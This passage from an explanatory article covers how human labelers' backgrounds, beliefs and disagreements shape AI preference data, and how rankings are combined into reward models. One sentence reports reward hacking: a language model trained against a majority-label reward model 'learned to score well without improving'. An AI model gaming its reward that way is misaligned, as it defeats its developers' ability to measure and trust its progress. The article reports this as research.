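| Being a woman | about 0.16 | 2% |
| Being Black rather than white | about 0.10 | 1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Sap and colleagues reported the gender and race results as gaps between group averages, which convert to roughly the correlations shown. The shares overlap, since people who hold one of these beliefs often hold the others.

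Black participants gave the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. Ratings varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one only about 58% of the time. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to.

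In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post had six raters: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

The link between racist beliefs and ratings is probably somewhat inflated, because the questions about beliefs concerned racial inequality, which is close to the subject of the posts, and people in the first study answered them after giving their ratings. Still, beliefs mattered much more than race. A developer could hire a team that matches the country's ethnic mix but nearly all votes the same way.

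Safety judgments also vary from person to person. For the smaller of the two collections in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed to recruit equal numbers of Americans from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups. All 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Differences between groups therefore cannot arise from their having judged different conversations.

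After removing 19 people for poor work, the researchers had 104 raters, including 13 multiracial raters and between 21 and 25 from each of the Asian, Black, Latino and white groups. Ages were less balanced, with 49 raters belonging to Generation Z. Aroyo and colleagues reported that some demographic traits influenced judgments of safety more than others, but the paper gives few figures on how far the groups' judgments differed. It mainly compares how well the members of each ethnic group agreed with each other. Latino raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. With at most 25 raters, each group is a small sample of its ethnic population, even if those raters judge many conversations.

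### Asking people in many countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website that finds research participants, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four of 21 models, and scored each answer on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers matched samples of about 300 people to the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

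The models' ranking changed depending on who judged them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But random groups of 100 participants often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. People from different regions also asked about different subjects, and a model may do well on one subject and badly on another.

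Kirk and colleagues also used the PRISM data to simulate choosing one model for everybody. They let a sample of people pick the model they rated highest, then checked how satisfied the wider population would have been with it. In the American data, samples of 100 men tended to choose models that satisfied the population less than those chosen by 100 people of both sexes. Samples of 100 white people chose models that satisfied the whole population slightly more, on average, than those chosen by representative samples of the same size, but satisfied people who were not white less.

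No model would have satisfied everyone. American participants preferred even the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time when it was among the up to four answers they compared.

Meta's *Community Alignment* project used fixed prompts and a much larger sample. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, in nationally representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three expressed different values. One might lean toward tradition or religion and another toward secular reasoning, while the third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

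The researchers scored each person on two scales from 0 to 1, one running from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security to self-expression. In every country, scores centered on 0.5, the value for balanced answers, but spread widely on both scales. Some of this spread must be chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts per scale. If people had chosen at random among the three prepared answers, the average would also have been 0.5, and about a quarter of scores would have been more than 0.2 away from it. Comparing people's scores on one half of their prompts with those on the other half would show how much of the spread was stable.

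The project's finding about the models is more secure. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward tradition. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The range of answers matters to anyone planning to recruit varied labelers, because a labeler who wants a religious answer to a question about grief cannot express that preference by choosing among four secular ones.

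To test the effect on training, the researchers replaced the labelers with an AI judge that always chose the completion closer to one particular value. Models fine-tuned on its choices among ordinary completions hardly moved toward that value, while those fine-tuned on its choices among deliberately varied completions beat the original model about 70–90% of the time. The judge applied the same value in both cases, so the difference came from the completions, and recruiting a wider range of labelers would not have fixed the weak result with ordinary ones.

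Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons of varied answers from 3,603 paid annotators in the five countries. At least ten people judged the same completions for each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study their disagreements.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four completions per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same completions according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

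This level of agreement with the model implies less agreement among people. If each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing with the model on a comparison, two people will agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the document. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the rankings, postponed others and rejected the rest. It focused on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreements between participants for later research. In an account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

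### When background explains little

Other results suggest that developers need not worry much about who the labelers are. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labelers they hadn't been trained on almost as accurately as those of labelers they had (69.6% against 72.4%). The unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than the training team did (77.3% against 72.6%), and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the team did.

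These are good signs that the models had not just memorized the habits of a few contractors, but they are weaker evidence about people in general. The unseen labelers in the reward model test belonged to the same screened team as the rest, followed the same instructions and probably included people from the same countries. The average can also hide exceptions. It would still have been 69.6% if the models had done no better than guessing for one unseen labeler in ten and predicted 71.8% of the others' choices. A harder test would have been to train without any of the Bangladeshi labelers, for example, and then predict their choices.

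The unscreened labelers came from the same two suppliers, and OpenAI published nothing about their backgrounds, so their higher agreement doesn't indicate whether a more varied team would agree more or less. Preferring InstructGPT to GPT-3 was also easy in many cases, because GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all.

Evidence from other labeling tasks is stronger. Xu and Jurgens report that Biester and colleagues (2022) found no consistent link between demographic traits and labels for word similarity, sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that telling a model about annotators' demographic traits may improve its predictions only slightly. Davani and colleagues (2024) found that moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, which fits the results on racist beliefs and race. Xu and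 Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each of its members.

A trait that barely predicts individual choices can still change what a reward model learns. Suppose there are two equally large groups of labelers, and 60% of the first prefer the short answer to a question while 60% of the second prefer the long one. A developer who knew a labeler's group would guess their choice correctly only 60% of the time, and the trait would explain only 4% of the variation in choices. But a model trained on the first group's choices would learn to write short answers, and one trained on the second group's would learn to write long ones. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second preferred the short answer, both models would learn to write short answers. The make-up of the team therefore matters most where opinion is fairly evenly divided.

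Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a gap between groups may also arise because they interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, rather than because they want different things.

### How many labelers it takes to include a group

If a group makes up a share g of the pool, the chance that n randomly chosen labelers include none of its members is (1 − g)ⁿ. If the group is 10% of the pool and three labelers judge a comparison, this chance is 0.9³, or about 73%.

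| Group's share of the pool | Chance that three labelers include no member | Labelers needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

No one will collect 29 judgments on every comparison, and training doesn't require it. A reward model learns from the whole dataset, so even with one labeler per comparison, a group that provides a tenth of 30,000 judgments contributes 3,000. On a team of 40, though, those 3,000 judgments would come from about four people, and their personal habits would be hard to tell apart from the group's preferences.

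One member's choice is also weak evidence of a group's preference. If 70% of a group prefer answer A, a randomly chosen member will still choose B 30% of the time. To estimate the group's preference on one comparison to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 96 members, or about 960 people if the group makes up a tenth of a random sample. In a census-matched sample of 300, like the American one in PRISM, such a group has about 30 members, and the margin of error is 18 points. A representative sample can therefore be large enough to describe a country reasonably well but too small to reveal much about its minorities.

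### Quotas, separate panels and the people affected

The usual remedy is to recruit more members of small groups than their share of the population and then correct for it.

| Approach | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas with weighting | Recruits a set number from each group and weights their judgments by population | The overall estimate is less precise |
| Separate panels | Recruits a panel for each group and keeps the results apart | Someone still has to decide what a shared model should do |
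| People affected | Gives prompts about a group to members of that group, or counts their votes more | Someone has to decide who is affected |

Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 30% of its members prefer answer A, compared with 60% of the majority. A developer recruits 100 people from each group. Counting every vote equally gives A 45%, so B seems to win. Weighting the groups by their share of the population gives 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%, or 57%, so A wins. The weighted figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 7 for a random sample of 200. But recruiting 100 people from the minority shows its disagreement much more clearly than a random sample would, because a random sample would include only about 20 of its members.

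Researchers can apply demographic quotas after hiring annotators. Meta's annotators came from a data labeling platform, and Zhang and colleagues later selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Together, the subsets included 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, and the others' work stayed in the full dataset. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the lawyers who advised OpenAI, but it separates the decision to pay someone from the decision about how to use their answers. Balancing the subsets requires annotators to disclose personal information, which they should be free to refuse, as they were in DICES and PRISM.

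Separate panels make the most sense if the developer can use separate results, such as by offering a different default for each country. Even then, their value is limited, because preferences varied widely within each of Meta's five countries. A French panel gives one average for France, and many French people's preferences are far from it.

Weighting by population still leaves a small group outvoted on the subjects that concern it most. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to members of a minority when a text disproportionately affects them. For example, a user who asks a chatbot for a joke about a deaf coworker may be the best judge of whether it is funny, but the joke also affects the coworker. Deaf labelers may know which jokes are tired or cruel, but they will not all agree, and there may be too few of them to judge every such prompt. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 method that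 Xu and Jurgens describe, addresses the shortage by predicting how individual labelers would vote and letting the developer choose the make-up of the jury. The predictions still require enough real judgments from people like those on the jury.

Recruiting annotators by identity is sometimes a poor substitute for recruiting them by knowledge. Sap and colleagues recommend including annotators who speak African American English or understand that its typical words are not inherently toxic. Black and white participants gave posts in this dialect similar ratings, so recruiting by race alone might have changed little. A developer can instead test whether candidates understand the dialect, which also avoids asking about their race.

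### Screening for agreement without losing variety

Screening labelers by how often they agree with the researchers can undo careful recruitment by excluding people with different tastes. Suppose taste makes no difference on 70% of a ranking test's questions, and the other 30% depend on whether a person likes long answers, as the researchers do. A careful candidate who also likes long answers agrees with the researchers on 85% of each kind. An equally careful candidate who prefers short answers agrees on 85% of the first kind but 15% of the second, which is 64% overall (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15%). With a 75% cutoff, like OpenAI's soft one, the first candidate will usually pass and the second will usually fail. If the test contained only questions that the instructions settle, both would score 85%.

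Even checks unrelated to taste can change the make-up of a team. In DICES, the researchers looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. Those men may well have been careless, and keeping bad data to preserve a balance would be a mistake, so a developer who fills quotas before checking quality should expect to recruit again afterward.

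Recruiting a more varied group can also mean that each labeler gets less practice. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small partly because it was easier to communicate with full-time contractors, who could ask questions and learn the difficult cases. PRISM's participants spent about 70 minutes on the whole task. Meta's project was in between, with a training phase for everyone and a median of 26 conversations per annotator. A project could get both variety and practice by having a small, trained team check what the instructions prescribe, such as whether an answer is true, and a large, varied panel rank the answers that pass.

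### Which criteria call for expertise

PRISM offers some evidence on where to draw that line. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the scale. Most people want true answers, so the main difficulty is finding someone who can recognize them. In the earlier example about a tenant's deposit, one person who knows tenancy law is a better judge of the false 48-hour deadline than a representative sample of a thousand people who do not. For tone or the treatment of religion, it is much less clear what knowledge would make someone a better judge.

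Safety is harder to classify because it involves both facts and values. In DICES, a trust and safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five others checked the label. The experts and the majority of the raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and the reverse was true in 4%.

The gap may exist because the experts recognized dangers that ordinary people missed. OpenAI's reviewers made a similar argument about some of the public's preferences. People who rank four answers to one prompt cannot see whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But the DICES experts also helped write Google's rules for raters, so their labels may reflect company policy as much as superior knowledge. The majority vote may also account for some of the gap, since a conversation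 that 45% of raters consider unsafe can still count as safe.

Because the experts gave a reason for each label, a developer could test why raters disagree with them by showing the reasons to some of the raters and asking them to judge the conversations again, while others judge them again without the reasons. If raters change their minds when they learn that a recommended dose is dangerous, they had lacked a fact, and the developer should use experts for such cases. If they understand the reason and still consider a political joke harmless, they and the experts have different opinions, and there is no obvious reason why the experts' should count for more.

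## Turning several rankings into training data

A reward model gives each completion a single score, so the labelers' different rankings have to become one ordering. A developer can combine the rankings before training or train on all of them, which combines them in the process. Either way, some rule determines whose preferences count, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### Combining rankings into one

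Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and a model writes three. A is a risky joke about the groom, B is warm, and C is dull. Three labelers find the joke funny and rank the toasts A, B, C. Two find it cruel and rank them B, C, A.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority by pair | A beats B 3–2 and C 3–2, and B beats C 5–0 | A, B, C |
| Average rank (Borda count) | B averages 1.6, A 1.8 and C 2.6 | B, A, C |
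| Fewest contradictions (Kemeny) | The order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 pairwise choices, and the next best order contradicts 5 | A, B, C |

B has the best average rank because two labelers put the joke last, while nobody put the warm toast below second. Without C, the dull toast, the average ranks would be 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so the joke would win. A developer can therefore change the winner by adding a completion that nobody ranks first.

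Kemeny's method has to compare every possible order of the completions. Four completions have 24 possible orders and nine have 362,880, which a computer can still check. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that voting rules beyond a simple plurality often need richer information about people's preferences. Labelers provide this information when they rank all the completions rather than only choosing between two.

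Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three labelers rank three completions as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group has no favorite, even though each labeler's ranking is consistent and may contain no mistakes. Average ranks produce a tie, because each completion averages 2. Kemeny's method also produces a tie, because each of the three original rankings contradicts four of the nine pairwise choices. A reward model fits these rankings best by giving all three completions the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair although the labelers split two to one. Recording a three-way tie seems better than letting the software break it alphabetically.

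### Weighting labelers by reliability

These methods count every labeler equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with the majority's answers, measures how often each person matches them, recalculates the answers with more weight on the people who matched more often, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. In the simplest version, a person who is right a share r of the time gets a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)). That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0 for someone who guesses, and −2.20 for someone who is right 10% of the time.

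CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, adds a similar estimate to the Bradley-Terry formula. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, each worker k has a reliability η between 0 and 1. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

P(worker k prefers A) = η_k × p + (1 − η_k) × (1 − p)

A worker with an η of 1 follows the formula, one with 0.5 chooses at random, and one with 0 reverses it. This helps when a labeler thinks that 1 means worst, because the software can learn to reverse her rankings.

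The same calculation can reverse a minority's preferences. Suppose ten labelers compare pairs that differ only in length. Seven prefer long answers, three prefer short ones, and each follows their own taste 90% of the time. The software can't distinguish taste from accuracy, so it estimates that the larger group is right 90% of the time and the smaller group 10% of the time. It then counts the smaller group's votes for short answers as evidence for long ones, so a seven-to-three split has the same effect as a unanimous vote for the long answer.

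A minority usually loses less influence than this. If length matters on only 30% of pairs, the three labelers match the majority's answers 66% of the time and get a weight of 0.66 instead of 2.20. Their votes count less than a third as much as the others', even on questions of fact, where they are just as accurate. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes related models that treat an unreliable annotator's comparisons as nearly random and give consistent annotators more influence. These models work well if the annotators are all trying to find the same answer.

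*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* adds that CrowdBT cannot detect biased workers or learn anything from their biased answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews later methods that model such biases explicitly. These methods still need a way to distinguish bias from preference. A developer can provide one by estimating labelers' reliability only from comparisons that the instructions settle, such as those between a true answer and a false one. A labeler's preference for short answers would then not reduce the weight given to their comparisons.

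### What a split vote does to the scores

Suppose four labelers compare A and B, and three prefer A. The developer has four main options.

| Option | What the reward model receives | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison | Nothing | None |
| Keep the majority label | A is better | Unlimited |
| Keep every label | A three times, B once | 1.10 |
| Train on proportions | 75% prefer A | 1.10 |

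Under Bradley-Terry, a score gap of d gives A odds of e^d to 1, so a three-to-one split corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. A majority label discards the fourth labeler's vote. The reward model's loss is then 0.29 at a gap of 1.10, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart, as it would after a unanimous vote. Keeping every label and using proportions both lead to the same gap, but a comparison with five labelers counts five times if the developer keeps every label and only once with proportions.

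One label per comparison is enough to preserve a split when there are many similar pairs. If 75% of people prefer the detailed answer in each pair, single labels will favor it 75% of the time, and the best gap is still 1.10. Using the majority of three labels on each pair raises that share to 84% and the gap to 1.69. Majority labels identify the more popular answer more reliably, but they overstate how many people prefer it.

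*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly compared proportions with majority labels. The table shows how well reward models built on a one-billion-parameter language model predicted the choices in PPE, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

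| Training data | Accuracy, proportions | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, proportions | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |

Models trained on majority labels and on proportions were about equally good at picking the preferred completion, but majority labels made two of the three models more overconfident. On another benchmark, some models were more accurate with majority labels and others with proportions. Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref for reinforcement learning. The language model soon got worse when its reward model had been trained on majority labels, because it learned to score well without improving. A separate reward model scored the results, so they are not direct evidence of what people would have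 preferred.

Results from text classification are also mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated parts, a model trained on label proportions found 70.6% of the most disputed kind, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels, though the training objective also differed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, found that training on proportions changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on more than it changed how closely they agreed overall.

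### The Borda count inside ordinary training

Ordinary preference learning applies a voting rule even when a developer keeps every label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people with different aims compare the same completions, a Bradley-Terry model orders the completions by Borda count, defined here as the average probability that a completion beats another one.

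The best-fitting scores make each completion's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the completion with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

Among the wedding toasts, the joke wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, and the warm toast always beats the dull one. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for the warm toast, 1.24 for the joke and 0 for the dull toast. With these scores, the model predicts that 42% of people prefer the joke to the warm toast, although 60% of the labelers did. Training on majority labels instead would have put the joke first, so the same five rankings can train a model to write either toast.

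The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model that can give any completion any score. A real reward model is trained on a few completions per prompt and has to generalize from them, so its scores may not follow the Borda count exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to every other student, who finds it annoying. If 20% of users have low incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. No method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone,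 because they do not record how much each choice matters to the person making it. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, the researchers point out, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

A Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who like the joke ranked the dull toast second, the warm toast's average rank would worsen to 2.0 and the joke would win with 1.8. Paid labelers rarely care which toast wins, but users who rank answers about a political candidate might care which answer wins.

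### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score per completion cannot show why a vote was close. People may consider two toasts equally good, or half may love the joke in one of them while the other half hate it. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives each toast a 50% chance of being preferred.

Zhang and colleagues, who coded the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested what reward models learn from that disagreement. They trained one model on combined labels from HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness ratings. It scored the two completions in a pair almost as far apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite ones (an average gap of 1.34) as when they agreed (1.57). The average gap was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

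They then trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each completion's score. The difference between two scores follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With the same average and a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split evenly between the two completions. Another version predicts the share of annotators who would give a completion each rating from 1 to 5.

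Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models recognized contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two completions' scores as the sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
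|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, because the model puts the wrong pair first 38% of the time. Keeping every label did not help Bradley-Terry identify contested pairs. In MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence from 79% to 67% even where annotators agreed.

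A model that learns only which completion won has difficulty predicting a spread. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. They added rough labels that marked each completion as poor, middling or good, which raised accuracy on one benchmark from 78.3% to as much as 83.1% for their largest model trained on MultiPref. But AI models supplied these labels, and one of them scored 93.1% on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement probably came from what that model had already learned. Human labelers could supply similar information by rating each completion before ranking the set, as they did for InstructGPT.

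A large spread can result from different labeling instructions rather than different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the completions explained 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. Much of the additional disagreement in the combined data must have come from the different instructions.

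The mixture also affected safety. The researchers tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts. For a model that predicted a spread of scores and marked down completions with a large spread, the figure was 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Marking down disputed completions makes sense for dangerous requests, but for requests such as wedding toasts it would favor completions that are merely inoffensive.

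*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models instead of one. If 30% of people prefer A to B, about 30% of the reward models should score A higher. Each reward model then represents a coherent set of preferences and can be used to train a separate language model. The method does not require records of which labeler made which choice. Someone still has to decide which language model each user gets.

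### When filtering helps

Removing doubtful labels before training may not improve the reward model. In the 2020 summary project, leaving out the weakest labelers did not help. The reward model also did better when low-confidence labels were included, although they were less useful than confident ones.

Some newer projects filter annotations heavily. *HelpSteer2* (2024) excluded about half of all annotations, and agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706. Better work by annotators explains part of the increase, but removing annotations that disagree also raises agreement automatically. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. If five people answer −2, −1, −1, +2 and +2, where negative numbers favor the first completion, the three closest answers are −2, −1 and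 −1. A three-to-two split then becomes a unanimous preference, and the two people who strongly preferred the second completion are dropped from the data.

The best evidence for filtering comes from large public collections. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2 did not improve on their starting model, while adding filtered ones improved it steadily. Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs helped further, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong, or at least contradicted the benchmarks. AI models had produced many of the public labels, so this is weak evidence about disagreement between careful people.

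Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, studied five public datasets for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In four of them, an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. The researchers combined good prompts and pairs on which the reward model agreed into a new dataset. It was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly tested skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so a loss of minority tastes would hardly have affected the scores. The reward model also agreed with the recorded choices about as often as two people in the summary project agreed with each other, which was 72% of the time.

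Filtering out inattentive people also appeared useful in *Users as Annotators* (2025), raising average reward scores by more than 10%. But the users were simulated, and a reward model's choices were treated as those of a fully attentive person, so there were no real differences in taste for the filter to remove.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tested filtering on a question of taste. For each pair of chatbot replies, three people judged which was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on unanimous pairs only, on every label including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They found that data with less agreement could train the models effectively, but warned that factual tasks may need stricter standards.

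Filtering therefore seems to help most when it removes labels that are wrong by some standard other than disagreement. For example, a labeler has probably made a mistake in preferring code that does not run, but not in finding a reply boring. It makes sense to remove labels for a stated reason, such as a misread instruction, and to test the result against unfiltered labels, since a test set with only unanimous pairs would not show what the filter removed. Dropping disputed items is easier to justify when building a test that needs one right answer per question, as Jin and colleagues did for Omni-Reward.

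### Keeping one ranking together

Because the comparisons from one ranking share completions, Ouyang and colleagues put them all in one training batch, which kept InstructGPT's reward model from memorizing its data. They also divided the loss for each ranking by its number of comparisons. Otherwise, a ranking of nine completions would count six times as much as a ranking of four, because it produces 36 comparisons instead of 6. Dividing the loss also limits the harm if a labeler enters the longer ranking upside down, because the 36 wrong comparisons, which all come from one mistake, together carry only the weight of one ranking.

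If some comparisons from a ranking are in the training data and others are in the test data, a reward model can also score well on the test by remembering the completions. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts were in both sets.

### What to record and release

Each of these choices discards information, and a developer can reconsider the choice only if the original judgments still exist. For example, the developer who clarified the instructions for the wine-stain answers could have kept this record for labelers 4 and 5.

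| Record | Labeler 4 | Labeler 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Instruction version | 1 | 1 |
| Reason | "I was told to prefer short answers" | "I would rather read one line" |
| Ranking under version 2 | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D |

The original rankings are identical, and the developer can tell why one of them changed only from the reasons. The developer can use the identifiers to look for the same pattern in each person's other rankings, and the instruction versions to find which rankings need checking. The record should also include strength of preference, ties and the order in which the completions appeared on the screen.

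HelpSteer2 shows why it helps to release individual labels. The dataset at first included only average scores, and an average of 3 can come from raters who all chose 3 or from a mixture of 1s and 5s. The individual annotations were added later. Zhang and colleagues needed them to study why people disagreed and to train models on the spread of ratings. They also released individual annotations for MultiPref. Xu, Santosh and Plank want other developers to release individual labels too.

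Releasing more information can make labelers identifiable. Only one of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey was Zimbabwean, so publishing nationalities beside random identifiers could have revealed which rankings were that person's. Developers can publish broad groups instead of nationalities, check written reasons for personal details, and ask labelers for permission before collecting the data.

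Individual labels remain useful even when a developer has to settle on one answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare this to a court, where the majority decides the case and dissenting judges record their reasons.
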